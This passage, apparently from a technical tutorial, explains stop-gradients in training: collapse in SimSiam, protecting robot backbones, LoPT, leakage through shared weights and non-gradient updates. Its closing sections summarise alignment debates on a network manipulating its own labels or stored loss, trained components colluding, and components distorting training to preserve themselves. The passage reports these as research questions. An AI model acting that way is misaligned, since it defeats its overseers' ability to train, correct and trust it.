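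Removing the predictor also gave 0.1%. Without it, the first half of the loss trains z₁ toward z₂ and the second half trains z₂ toward z₁, so each half restores the gradient path that the other blocks. The combined gradient is exactly half the gradient with no paths blocked. But a one-sided loss without the predictor also failed, so the restored paths don't fully explain the failure.

Two numbers are enough to reproduce the pattern. Let x₁ and x₂ be two noisy copies of an input x, where x² averages 1 and the square of the independent noise averages 0.25. The encoder multiplies its input by w, the predictor multiplies by p, and the loss is ½(p·w·x₁ − w·x₂)². Averaged over the data, the gradient for w is

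w(1.25p² − 2p + 1.25) without a stop-gradient

p·w(1.25p − 1) with a stop-gradient on w·x₂

The bracket in the first line is never below 0.45, so training always shrinks w toward zero, and the outputs collapse. The second line is zero at p = 0.8, which is also the predictor's best value, so w can stay constant. Without the predictor, p is fixed at 1, and w shrinks even with the stop-gradient, though half as fast as it would without the stop-gradient.

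Whether w shrinks to zero also depends on where training starts. From w = 1 and p = 1, training with small steps ends at w = 0.8. From w = 0.5 and p = 1, w shrinks to zero while p is still about 0.87. These numbers do not apply to SimSiam, which normalises the length of its outputs while this toy model does not, but they show that a stop-gradient can fail to prevent collapse from some starting points.

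Chen and He suggested that SimSiam, much like a clustering algorithm, alternates between assigning a target vector to each image and training the encoder to match those targets while they are held fixed. In support, they found that holding the targets fixed for 10 or 100 steps worked slightly better than refreshing them at every step. They also replaced the predictor with a running average of each image's outputs and reached 55.0% accuracy. But they said this account does not explain why the outputs don't collapse. They tentatively suggested that a randomly initialised network starts with scattered outputs, and that the alternation makes a constant output hard to reach from there.

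Later work supplied proofs for simpler networks. *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021) proved that the stop-gradient is essential in a linear version. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, dropped that proof's extra assumptions. They showed that, in the linear case, minimising the original loss always leads to collapse unless training uses a stop-gradient or a slowly moving average of the encoder as the target. They also found that the two procedures, which in general minimise neither the original loss nor any other smooth function, still avoid collapse.

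Accounts of the mechanism differ. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) takes the direction in which training pushes a prediction p₁ and splits it into two parts, p₂ and a remainder, z₂ − p₂. The part of this remainder shared by all images points away from the outputs' centre, which keeps the outputs from bunching together. In a mirrored variant of SimSiam, the corresponding part points toward the centre, and the network collapses. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) instead follows Chen and He in arguing that the stop-gradient makes alternation possible. In its experiments, adding a trainable predictor was enough to prevent collapse without a loss term that penalizes constant outputs.

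Two papers examine when collapse occurs. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reduces the problem to a set of vectors that training moves directly, and finds that a stop-gradient together with a shared projection head allows solutions in which the classes stay separate. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) studies a wider family of networks that predict one view's representation from another's. It describes training in terms of two opposing forces: a driving force, which comes from how the views are made and how well the predictor matches its target, and a decay force, which comes from the predictor's capacity and the data. The outputs collapse when the decay force is larger. Both the proofs and the experiments show that the stop-gradient matters, and the predictor results show that its effect depends on the rest of the network.

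### Knowledge insulation: protecting a robot's language model

SimSiam blocks a gradient to prevent a useless solution, while engineers who build robot controllers do it to protect what the trunk has already learned. Their trunk, which they call the backbone, is a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. They add an action expert, a smaller network that turns the backbone's features into continuous movements. The expert starts from random weights, so its early gradients are of little use for training the backbone and can damage what it has learned.

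Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, cut this path at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The two networks meet only in their attention layers, where the expert compares its own queries with the backbone's keys and then reads the matching values. The cut therefore goes on the keys and values:

```
K   = concat(sg(K_backbone), K_expert)
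V   = concat(sg(V_backbone), V_expert)
out = attention(Q_expert, K, V)       # in every layer
```

*FineART* (2026), which uses the same method for two-armed robots, explains why the action loss then has zero gradient on the backbone. The backbone never takes the expert's features as input, so the loss can reach it only through the backbone's keys and values. Every layer needs a stop-gradient, because one missed layer would let the loss reach all the backbone layers that feed it.

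The backbone still has to learn about robots, so Driess and colleagues train it to predict the same movements as discrete tokens and mix in general image and text data. At run time the robot uses only the expert, because producing movements token by token is slow. An earlier model took about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement this way. In the forward pass, an attention mask blocks information from passing between the discrete and continuous versions of a movement. Without the mask, one output could copy the answer from the other.

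Driess and colleagues argue that the stop-gradient makes sense if and only if the backbone also learns to predict actions through its own outputs. Their results with a frozen backbone support this. It kept all its knowledge but never learned from robot data, and the robot scored 0%.

The speedup over π₀, the company's earlier model, is weak evidence for the cut itself. π₀ needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance on clearing a table, but it also lacked the loss on discrete tokens, which could explain the difference. A more direct comparison keeps both losses and removes only the stop-gradient. Without the cut, the robot followed spoken-style instructions worse when putting items in a drawer. When training also included general image and text data, the uncut model could follow instructions well on clearing a table too, though the version trained on many kinds of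 robot completed less of the task. Adding this data therefore partly substitutes for the cut in protecting the backbone's knowledge.

Driess and colleagues gave each model only 10 attempts at each real-world task. On DROID, a public benchmark with real robots, their method scored 0.55 and π₀ scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. Their method succeeded 85.8% of the time on a set of long simulated tasks, compared with 94.5% for a competing model, although it achieved record results on two other sets of tasks. Training with both kinds of output takes about 20% more compute per step.

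Other groups have adopted the method, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists it as a refinement that works across several designs. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, uses it because the expert's gradient would weaken the model's ability to understand instructions and recognize rare instruments. LabVLA multiplies the expert's loss by 10, while Driess and colleagues use 1. Because the gradient path is blocked, each loss trains its own set of weights, so the multiplier does not trade one loss off against the other. Under plain gradient descent it changes only the expert's step size, and Adam's rescaling removes most of that effect.

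### LoPT: keeping a task out of a model's first half

The same idea applies within a single language model. Post-training adapts a finished model to a narrower task, and the task's gradient can damage abilities that the model already had. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Local Learning*, put one stop-gradient at the middle layer. Their method, LoPT, trains the second half on the task. The first half learns to keep its output informative enough for a small added network to reconstruct the model's input embeddings, the vectors that stand for the words. Each training step has three parts:

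1. Update the first half and the added network on the reconstruction loss.
2. Recompute the first half's output and detach it.
3. Update the second half on the task loss.

The largest effect appeared when they trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, a general set of 52,000 instructions:

| Version | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 69.67 | 44.54 |
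| Full gradient | 46.62 | 30.50 |
| LoPT | 72.10 | 46.03 |

Averaged over seven benchmarks, LoPT beat the full gradient by 7.22 points on this model and by 1.32 and 1.97 points on two Qwen models. The benefit mostly disappeared when the training data resembled the test. After training on mathematics problems, the Qwen models scored about the same with either method. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the two methods' scores on that benchmark differed by less than 0.4 points. LoPT cut peak memory by 23% to 36% in supervised training because it doesn't have to store the first half's intermediate results for the task's backward pass.

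Shi and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods. A smaller rate might have limited the damage from the full gradient, so their figures do not show how much of Llama's 25-point advantage in mathematics would remain if the learning rate were tuned separately for each method.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the reconstruction loss helps more than freezing the first half. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LoPT beat freezing by an average of 1.24 points in supervised training and 1.64 in reinforcement learning. These margins are hard to trust because, in another test, they randomly changed the first 14 layers by about two parts in ten million, roughly as much as LoPT changes them, and individual scores moved by up to 1.5 points. A change that small is close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, so much of the movement may be noise in the evaluation.

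Freezing therefore comes close to LoPT here but fails completely in the robot models, probably because a language model's first half has already learned from huge amounts of text like the new task's, while the robot backbone had never learned to control a robot. Cutting the network further, into four separate blocks, did not help LoPT overall. Qwen's score for following instructions rose from 51.46 to 52.60, but its mathematics score fell from 87.21 to 85.59. Changing the first half's local loss from reconstructing its input to predicting the next word made the results much worse.

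### How the trunk leaks

Knowledge insulation works because the action expert's loss has no other route into the backbone. Two heads on a common trunk are different. Suppose the trunk produces a single number s, and each head adds a number of its own:

A = s + a,  B = s + b

The designer wants B to follow A and adds the consistency term (A − B)². The trunk cancels out of it, since A − B = a − b, so the true gradient with respect to s is zero. With a stop-gradient on A, the cancellation fails:

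∂/∂s (sg(A) − B)² = −2(A − B)

This is nonzero whenever the outputs disagree. Start with s = 1, a = 2 and b = 0, and take one step of size 0.1 on the consistency term alone:

| Version | s | a | b | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Full gradient | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Stop-gradient on A | 1.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Stop-gradients on A and on the s in B | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.4 |

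Although the stop-gradient on A was meant to keep A from changing, A moved by 0.4, the same distance as under the full gradient but in the opposite direction. If training continues on this term alone, both outputs end at 5, even though A started at 3.

The general rule follows from the chain rule. When a loss L reaches the trunk through B, the resulting trunk step of size η changes A by approximately

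ΔA ≈ −η(∂L/∂B)(∇A·∇B)

where ∇A and ∇B are the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the shared parameters. A is safe to first order only if ∂L/∂B is zero or the two output gradients are perpendicular. Otherwise A moves, and the sign of the inner product determines which way. The loss L need not be a consistency term. B's ordinary training loss leaks into A in the same way.

On inputs where A has a training target, A's own loss can correct the drift. In the example, adding ½(A − 3)² lets the network settle at A = 3 again. On inputs where A has no target, nothing corrects the drift directly, and the designer may care most about those inputs.

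In the last row of the table, head B receives a detached copy of the trunk's output. This stops the gradients of all of B's losses from reaching the trunk, and A then stays at exactly 3. However, B can use only the features that other losses have trained into the trunk, the same limitation that made the frozen robot backbone fail. The alternative is to give B its own copy of some layers, which makes the network larger. The same choice arises for a question-answering model with one head that answers honestly and another that predicts human answers.

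Shared parameters can also let a loss affect part of a network that its gradient is blocked from reaching. Many language models use the same table of numbers to turn words into vectors at the input and vectors into words at the output. In such a model, LoPT's task loss would change the table at the output, and so change the input to the first half, even though the gradient is blocked at the boundary between the halves. Shi and colleagues therefore give the input and output separate tables before training.

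Hiding an output from a grader does not block the gradient path through shared weights. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides its models' reasoning text in this way, but training on the graded answer still changes weights that produce the reasoning.

### Checking that a block holds

A designer can test a cut by running each loss backward on its own. For a network in which B's losses should train only head B:

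```
clear all gradients
(loss_B + consistency).backward()
check: every trunk and head-A gradient is missing or zero
check: at least one head-B gradient is nonzero
```

The second check catches a program that has accidentally cut every gradient path. The test should also run on a partly trained network, because if head B's weights start at zero, no gradient reaches the trunk through head B on the first step even when the path is open, and a faulty cut would pass the test.

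Detaching the inputs of a calculation doesn't protect the weights inside it. Yousefiramandi (2026), in *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks*, found this error in his own code when he audited a network whose blocks each train on a local loss. One term in a block's loss recomputed the previous block's score from its components. In simplified form:

```
score = prev_block.mix(sg(parts))     # gradient reaches the mixing weights
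score = sg(prev_block.mix(parts))     # no gradient reaches them
```

The code used the first form, so each block's loss produced a nonzero gradient on four mixing weights in the previous block. In an earlier version, gradients leaked in a similar way into all the preceding blocks.

Neither leak changed the trained networks. Every block had its own optimiser, which held only that block's parameters and cleared their gradients before the block's next backward pass. The program computed the stray gradients and then discarded them, which Yousefiramandi calls the orphaned-gradient regime. He distinguishes this from a cut graph, where the forbidden path does not exist and so no stray gradients arise. In the corrected code, previous blocks' outputs and scores enter a loss only through stop-gradients, and a short proof shows that this makes the gradient on every earlier block zero.

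Discarding gradients is the more fragile protection. If a programmer later merged the optimisers or moved the line that clears the gradients, training could start applying the leaked gradients without any error message. Discarding also cannot protect a shared trunk. Software adds the gradients from all the losses into one stored number per parameter, so after an ordinary backward pass on the summed loss, B's share can't be separated from A's and discarded.

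Yousefiramandi's audit tests the real training function rather than a simplified copy. For each of four training programs, a script runs a tiny configuration and checks for gradients that cross between blocks. In the old code, it found them only on the mixing weights, where they were still present when the optimiser cleared them. It found none in the corrected code, and after three batches all parameters were bit-for-bit identical to those from the old code.

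A designer can detect influences that a gradient test misses by running the same training step twice from the same state, with and without head B's losses, and comparing the trunk and head A afterwards. Many training programs shrink the whole gradient when its total length exceeds a limit, so a large gradient on head B can shorten the trunk's step even though no path connects B's loss to the trunk. Optimisers can also move a parameter whose current gradient is zero, through momentum from earlier steps or a rule that shrinks all parameters.

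The most direct test of a consistency term is to compare A's outputs before and after one step on B's losses alone, using a fixed set of inputs that includes some without training targets. In the example with the stop-gradient on A, this test shows A moving from 3 to 3.4, even though the derivative with respect to output A is zero, as the programmer intended.

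## Working out what a blocked update optimises

Even when a stop-gradient blocks exactly the paths the designer chose, it can change what training minimises. The update may follow the gradient of a function other than J, or it may not be the gradient of any function. You can find out which with one calculation.

### The symmetry test

Write g = −U for the direction that each step goes against, so that ordinary training has g = ∇J. Let M be the matrix of derivatives of g:

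Mᵢⱼ = ∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ

If g is smooth on the whole parameter space, it is the gradient of some function exactly when M is symmetric everywhere, meaning Mᵢⱼ = Mⱼᵢ for every pair of parameters.

Half of this is a fact from calculus. If g = ∇J, then Mᵢⱼ is the second derivative of J with respect to θᵢ and θⱼ, and the order of differentiation makes no difference. For the other half, symmetry guarantees that adding up g along a straight line from the origin gives a function with the right gradient:

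J(θ) = ∫₀¹ g(sθ)·θ ds

A stop-gradient usually breaks the symmetry. Take a loss O(θ, sg(θ)), whose semi-gradient is g(θ) = ∇₁O(θ, θ). Moving to a new parameter setting changes the stopped copy of θ as well as the open one, so M has two parts:

M = ∇₁₁O + ∇₁₂O

The first part is a matrix of ordinary second derivatives, so it is always symmetric. Entry (i, j) of the second part, ∇₁₂O, measures how the stopped copy of θⱼ affects the derivative for the open copy of θᵢ. This need not equal the effect of the stopped copy of θᵢ on the derivative for the open copy of θⱼ. Differentiating the full gradient gives two further terms, ∇₂₁O and ∇₂₂O, which restore the symmetry. A blocked update lacks these terms, so it passes the test only if ∇₁₂O is itself symmetric. This holds for SimSiam's loss without the predictor, because its two blocks mirror each other.

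M is far too large to write out for a real network, but a program can spot-check it. Choose two random directions u and v and a small number ε, and compare

u·[g(θ + εv) − g(θ)]/ε with v·[g(θ + εu) − g(θ)]/ε

If the two numbers differ by more than the approximation error, g is not the gradient of any smooth function. Agreement on a few pairs doesn't prove that g is a gradient, since the asymmetry may lie in directions that weren't tested. Every evaluation has to use the same batch of data, and the check has to use g as it is before the optimiser processes it, because Adam's steps also depend on past gradients.

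### Two outputs and a penalty on disagreement

Suppose a network has two outputs, a and b, each with its own parameter. The first has target 1, the second has target 0, and a consistency term with weight k pulls them together:

J = ½(a − 1)² + ½b² + ½k(a − b)²

The designer puts a stop-gradient on a in the last term. The full gradient and the semi-gradient are then

∇J = (a − 1 + k(a − b), b + k(b − a))

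g = (a − 1, b + k(b − a))

At k = 1, the derivative matrix of g has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 2). The entries off the diagonal are 0 and −1, so g fails the test. The two kinds of training also end in different places:

| Update | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Semi-gradient | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

No function has g as its gradient, because the line integral of g around a closed path is not always zero. On the square path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), the four sides contribute −½, 0, ½ and −1, which sum to −1. If g were the gradient of a function, this sum would be the function's change from (0, 0) back to (0, 0), which must be zero.

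Semi-gradient updates that start at the minimum of J, (2/3, 1/3), move away from it. There g is (−1/3, 0), so the first step raises a. b then rises too, and J increases from 1/6 to 1/4. An engineer plotting J would see the loss rise even though the program has no bug.

If an update fails the test, its path isn't plain gradient descent on any function, but it can still move the outputs towards a fixed point. In this example, every small step brings the outputs closer to (1, ½).

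### Reading the end point as an equilibrium

The point (1, ½) has a simple description in game theory. Split J between two players:

L_A = ½(a − 1)²,  L_B = ½b² + ½k(a − b)²

Player A chooses a to minimise L_A. Player B takes a as given and chooses b to minimise L_B. A's best choice is a = 1 whatever B does, and B's best reply is b = ka/(1 + k), which is ½ when a = 1 and k = 1. Neither player can do better by changing its own number alone, so (1, ½) is a Nash equilibrium.

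The two losses add up to J, but the equilibrium doesn't minimise J, because the stop-gradient removes the gradient of B's loss with respect to a from A's update. If a fell to 2/3 and b to 1/3, A's loss would rise from 0 to 1/18 and B's would fall from 1/4 to 1/9, reducing the total by 1/12.

This reading needs each output to have its own parameters, because with a common trunk B's loss can also move a.

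### Approximating J or wanting the equilibrium

Designers use the same stop-gradient for two reasons. In the first case, J is the goal and the block only saves memory or keeps training stable. The outputs (2/3, 1/3) are then correct, and the extra 1/12 at (1, ½) is an error the designer has to bound.

In the second case, the goal is asymmetric, and B should follow A without A moving towards B. The correct end point is then (1, ½), and the full gradient's end point is wrong. The program uses J only as a formula for computing its updates, so a rise in J is not a sign of failure. The quantities to monitor are L_A and L_B, plotted separately.

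The designer has to decide which case applies before training, because the same curve of J would be evidence of failure in only one of them. If the designer adds a stop-gradient because it worked and only afterwards describes the result as the intended equilibrium, nothing could show that the training had gone wrong.

### A field that never settles

An equilibrium can exist without training ever reaching it. Suppose x has the loss xy and y has the loss −xy. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). With simultaneous steps of size η, the update is

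x ← x − ηy,  y ← y + ηx

and the squared distance from the equilibrium changes by

x² + y² → (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

At η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% a step, or 37% over the roughly 63 steps it takes to circle the equilibrium once. After 1,000 steps, it is about 145 times its starting value. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't reverse it, and at η = 0.01 each circuit still adds about 3%. Alternating the updates, so that y's update uses the new x, keeps the path on a closed curve that still doesn't reach the equilibrium.

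A program can produce this field from a single loss with stop-gradients:

x·sg(y) − sg(x)·y

This loss is zero at every parameter setting, so its plot would be flat while the parameters spiral outwards.

The eigenvalues of M also predict this behaviour. Near a fixed point, small enough steps converge if every eigenvalue of M has a positive real part. In the two-output example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 2. In the present example, M has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and its eigenvalues are i and −i, whose real parts are zero. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so gradient descent with small steps cannot circle a fixed point in this way.

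A weak pull towards the equilibrium is enough to change the outcome. If x's loss also includes 0.05x² and y's includes 0.05y², each of the same steps of 0.1 shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.5%. Shen and colleagues draw example fields for blocked updates. In one, training still settles at the minimum, but in another the minimum is unstable, and a small disturbance sends training into a permanent loop around it.

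### With one parameter there is always an objective

If the network has a single parameter, M is a single number and the test always passes. Any continuous g then has an objective, which is its integral. In the earlier example x·sg(x), the semi-gradient is x and the objective is ½x², which has the same minimum as the original x², though in other cases the minima can differ.

Consider a forecaster that publishes a number w between 0 and 1, the share of a club's members who will come to a meeting. People come only if they expect others to, and the turnout is w². The squared-error loss is

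L = ½(w − w²)²

It is zero at w = 0 and at w = 1, where the forecast comes true. Ordinary supervised learning records the turnout and treats it as data, which amounts to a stop-gradient on w². The semi-gradient is then w − w², and its objective is

½w² − ⅓w³

Within the allowed range, this function has its minimum at 0 and its maximum at 1, so training from any starting point below 1 ends at 0. From w = 0.9, where the turnout is 0.81, the full gradient instead raises the forecast, because doing so narrows the gap between forecast and turnout. A third option is to put the stop-gradient on the forecast and train only the turnout to match it.

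| Update | End point from 0.3 | End point from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Stop-gradient on the turnout | 0 | 0 |
| Stop-gradient on the forecast | 1 | 1 |

The first stop-gradient fits the forecast to the world, and the second fits the world to the forecast. Both start from the same loss.

### The loss keeps its minimisers, but training may not reach them

A stop-gradient never changes the value of a loss, so it doesn't move the minimisers. In the forecasting example, 0 and 1 both minimise L and are fixed points of all three updates, but the choice of update changes which of them training reaches.

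Both points remain fixed because, with squared-error losses, each error contributes to the gradient in proportion to its size. Any setting that makes every error zero therefore makes the gradient zero, wherever the stop-gradients are. When the losses conflict, no setting makes every error zero, and the minimum of J may not be a fixed point, just as (2/3, 1/3) was not in the two-output example.

This limits what a theorem about a loss can say about blocked training. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a model to find the first mistake in a chain of reasoning when the training data records only whether the final answer was right. The model gives the chain up to each step t a probability pₜ that it contains an error, and combines these as

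p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ/α)

A small α puts most of the weight on the steps that look worst. Jia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the data and for a small enough α, only the correct labels minimise the expected loss. In practice, they put a stop-gradient on the weights wₜ to stabilise training. The theorem still describes the loss, but it does not cover the path that blocked training takes.

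The two paths can differ in direction. The full derivative of p̂ with respect to pₜ is

wₜ(1 + (pₜ − p̂)/α)

and the blocked one is just wₜ, which is always positive. Take two steps with scores 0.1 and 0.9, and let α = 0.2. Then p̂ is about 0.89. The full derivative for the first step is about −0.05, and the blocked derivative is about 0.02. If the final answer was wrong, training tries to raise p̂, so the full gradient lowers the first step's score while the blocked update raises it. Because the model's parameters affect both scores, these pushes also interact, and nothing in the theorem says how.

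### Flow maps: proofs for blocked training

The most detailed recent theory of such updates comes from work on image generators. Many of these generators turn random noise into a picture by following a velocity field, v(t, x), which gives the direction a partly formed picture x should move at time t. Following the field accurately takes many small steps, each requiring a run of the network. A flow map takes a picture at time t directly to its state at a later time u. Flow maps are awkward to train because the targets contain derivatives of the map that the network is still learning. Several methods put stop-gradients on those targets.

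Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow*, introduced one such method, SGFlow, and proved that its update fails the symmetry test. They reduced the loss to a single data point and two parameters, with d for the observed velocity:

L = (θ₁d)² − (θ₁(d − sg(θ₂)))²

The semi-gradient is

g₁ = 2θ₁θ₂(2d − θ₂),  g₂ = 0

The derivative of g₁ with respect to θ₂ is 4θ₁(d − θ₂), while that of g₂ with respect to θ₁ is zero. Their difference, the curl, is nonzero unless θ₁ = 0 or θ₂ = d. This counterexample shows that SGFlow does not in general descend any function. Goldstein and colleagues describe SGFlow as formally a two-player game.

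The SGFlow paper analyses where the update becomes zero. An ideal loss for this problem would contain the true velocity v, which is unknown, so SGFlow replaces it with the network's own estimate behind a stop-gradient. The paper proves that the blocked loss and the ideal loss have exactly the same stationary points. This holds because the estimate also appears outside the stop-gradient, in a term that trains it to match v and keeps the update from vanishing while the estimate is wrong. The paper warns that many stop-gradient losses lack such a term.

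In another method, MeanFlow, removing the stop-gradient gives the wrong answer. Training uses only noisy samples of the velocity, and MeanFlow's target multiplies each sample by the slope of the network's map. Without the stop-gradient, the squared error contains the squared noise times the squared slope, so training can lower the error by making the map flatter than it should be. With the stop-gradient, the noise enters the update only linearly and averages out. Goldstein and colleagues showed this with a bell-shaped target distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The blocked update converged to the correct values, while the full gradient found the right mean but a standard deviation of about 0.41.

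A third reason for a block, besides approximating J and wanting an equilibrium, is that the loss the program can compute is a biased version of the goal, and the semi-gradient happens to remove the bias.

### Stationary points and convergence

Shen and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with the SGFlow paper, proved a more general result. Suppose a function f trains on the loss

½|f − sg(T[f])|²

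where T computes the targets from f itself, possibly with some noisy labels. If f appears only once outside the stop-gradient and the labels enter T linearly, training stops exactly where f equals its own average target. A step of size 1, taken on the function's outputs directly, replaces f with T[f]. In the forecasting example, T squares the forecast. Repeated squaring drives any number below 1 to 0, which is where the blocked update ended. Temporal-difference learning has the same form. There, discounting future rewards makes T shrink the distance between any two functions, so only one fixed point exists.

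They also worked out when the value of the loss is informative. It splits into two parts:

L[f] = ½|f − average target|² + V[f]

V is the part of the loss L that comes from noise in the labels. If V is the same for every f, the stationary points are exactly the settings where L equals V, so a lower loss means f is closer to its average target. If V depends on f, as it does in MeanFlow and temporal-difference learning, a function with a lower loss may be further from a fixed point.

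For four ways of training flow maps, including MeanFlow, Shen and colleagues proved that the true flow map is the only stationary point. Two of the four need an additional loss that trains the velocity. The semi-gradients of all four fail the symmetry test, so the usual convergence theorems for gradient descent don't apply. Shen and colleagues proved convergence by solving the equations of training exactly. After training for a time τ, MeanFlow's map from t to u follows the true flow up to the moment

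u − e^(−τ)(u − t)

and covers the rest of the interval with the untrained map it started from. At τ = 3, the true flow already accounts for 95% of the interval. One of the other methods has the opposite order, with the untrained map first and the true flow after it.

The proof assumes that f can change freely at every input and that training is a continuous motion with exact averages, whereas a real network has shared parameters, finite steps and random batches. For three of the four methods, it also assumes that the network has already learned the velocity perfectly. In the numerical check, the formula matched a simulation almost perfectly, but the simulation used values on a grid instead of a neural network. The check confirms the algebra but gives little evidence about whether a trained network behaves the same way.

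Experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had mixed results. They were scored by FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. Moving more terms behind the stop-gradient improved one method's FID at 100 sampling steps from 5.8 to 2.8 and cut peak memory from 50.0 to 31.2 GiB. The same change to another method left its FID at 2.7 with 100 steps but worsened it from 25.3 to 47.6 with one step. In Goldstein and colleagues' comparison, SGFlow had the best FID at 10 steps, 4.00 against 4.08 for the next best, but at one step it scored 37.29 and MeanFlow scored 8.67. Evidently, a designer can't predict how good the images will be after a fixed amount of training just from knowing that the right answer is the only stationary point.

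### Optimising in one direction only

Researchers in AI alignment became interested in stop-gradients for a different reason. Some of them want systems that use certain means of reaching a goal but not others, such as an adviser that answers questions accurately but does not influence what people ask next. In *Partial Agency*, Demski (2019) offers what he calls very rough intuitions about how such systems arise. He writes the payoff as f(x, x), where x is the agent's behaviour. The first argument captures the direct effect of x on the payoff, and the second captures its effect through others who know x and respond to it. A Nash equilibrium maximises over only the first argument, just as a semi-gradient differentiates only the open copy of θ.

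His main example is belief. When a belief and the world disagree, a sound reasoner changes the belief. Changing the world to match the belief would reduce squared error just as well, so accuracy alone does not explain why learning changes only the belief. The forecaster with a stop-gradient on the turnout learns by adjusting its forecast to match the turnout, while the full gradient sometimes steers the turnout instead.

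Demski argues that ordinary supervised learning has this property by default. Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse. The gradient on the earlier question pushes against the worse answer. The gradient on the later question strengthens whatever parts of the network exploited the easy question, whether or not they had made it easy. Parts that exploit it without worsening the earlier answer do better, so the manipulation tends to die out. He concludes that learning normally produces partial agency, so designers need not start with a system that uses every channel and add incentives to cancel some of them.

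We can make the idea precise by letting fₙ(i) be the weight that decision n gives to reward i. If the weights are the same for every decision, all the decisions share one objective, the weighted total of the rewards, and the combined update is its gradient. If each decision gives weight only to its own reward, the system is completely myopic, and the decisions behave like separate players. This definition covers trade-offs over time but not the forecaster. A self-fulfilling forecast scores well on the question it answers, so a completely myopic system could still choose among such forecasts. The two-argument form covers the forecaster because it can treat the turnout as fixed even within a single question.

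In a reply to Demski's essay, Wei Dai accepted that gradient descent gives a network no reason to manipulate future questions, but pointed out that a network might manipulate the current label. A capable network that had learned to care about the stored value of its loss could try to overwrite that value. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because caring about a memory location requires a complicated model of the computer, and simpler goals would probably arise first. Demski granted that myopia may be a weaker property than optimising in one direction.

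A different reply attributed partial agency to the assumption that training examples are independent draws. An algorithm that cannot represent how one answer affects the next question cannot reward that effect. Demski at first accepted this explanation, then rejected it. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis, does not make this assumption, and he argued that it still would not learn to manipulate its data. A hypothesis with little weight can benefit from a prediction that manipulation has made easy without sacrificing accuracy to manipulate the data, so it gains weight relative to the hypothesis that did.

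The objection from simplicity is harder to dismiss. An agent that pursues its goal through every channel may be simpler to describe than one that ignores some of them, and learning tends to favour simple solutions. Demski answered that manipulators eventually lose in the limit of long training, but he conceded that they might still appear in practice. The commenter who had pointed to independent draws also doubted that the incentive would matter once a model could reason about its own situation and had a goal of its own. The symmetry test doesn't help with this last worry, because it describes the rule that changes the parameters and the worry is about what the resulting network does.

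### Several objectives and no single goal

If an update has no objective, a designer may wonder what the system is for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about a version of this question. Yudkowsky had said that people who don't know how to achieve a goal safely with one AI should not imagine they can do it with two or more. Christiano replied in *On heterogeneous objectives* that splitting a system this way just means training different parts for different objectives, without an explicit objective for the whole system.

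Christiano's example is the generative adversarial network, a game in which one part produces samples and the other tries to tell them from real data. At equilibrium, the samples have the same distribution as the data. Real systems fall short of that, and he sees no better description of one than the game itself, in which the system makes samples that it cannot distinguish from the training data. He adds that self-driving cars have separate components for vision, control and planning, and no precise definition of good driving. Designers work this way because they cannot turn what they really want into feedback for training.

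The examples in this section support the narrow part of Christiano's claim. The losses xy and −xy define an update that isn't the gradient of any single function, and the two-output equilibrium is a clear goal that isn't the minimum of J. The examples don't settle whether such a system is safe, and Christiano treats collusion as the most principled objection.

He illustrates it with two agents that can each steal a cookie for a payoff of 1. If the other agent interferes, the interfering agent gets 1 and the thief gets −2. If each agent can commit to interfering only when the other does, both steal every day, even though the payoffs seem to rule out stealing. Repeated play leads to the same result without commitment. On the pessimistic view, a designer should expect parts with objectives X and Y to end up jointly pursuing some mixture of the two, and never the separate behaviour the designer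 intended.

Christiano doubts that gradient descent behaves this way. Let fᵢ be the trained part at step i, and let Bᵢ be its input, which may depend on everything that happened before. When the losses are convex, stochastic gradient descent guarantees that, for any fixed alternative f′,

Σᵢ ℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ ℓ(f′(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) + R

where R grows more slowly than the number of steps. The alternative f′ faces the inputs that actually occurred. If stopping a theft would have lowered the loss on those inputs, training moves towards stopping it, even if this leads to worse inputs later. The trained part therefore gains nothing from sacrificing its own task to influence B.

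This comparison holds the inputs fixed, as a stop-gradient would, and does not establish whether the parts reach an equilibrium. For example, if two players have losses xy and −xy and follow a path that circles the origin, each player's loss averages zero. Any fixed alternative would also have averaged zero against the same opponent, so both players meet the guarantee on average without ever settling.

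Christiano also acknowledges that the theorem requires convex losses, which neural networks don't have. He expects that when very flexible models are trained for a very long time, some components could distort the training process to preserve themselves. He adds that other learning methods, such as temporal-difference learning, may have different properties. He concludes that collusion deserves study but is not yet a reason to reject designs with conflicting objectives.

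## Checking that the update stays close to the joint goal

When J is the goal, the difference between the blocked direction g and the full gradient ∇J is an error. This error is harmless under a few conditions, most of which a designer can test on a real network.

### When the dropped term is zero

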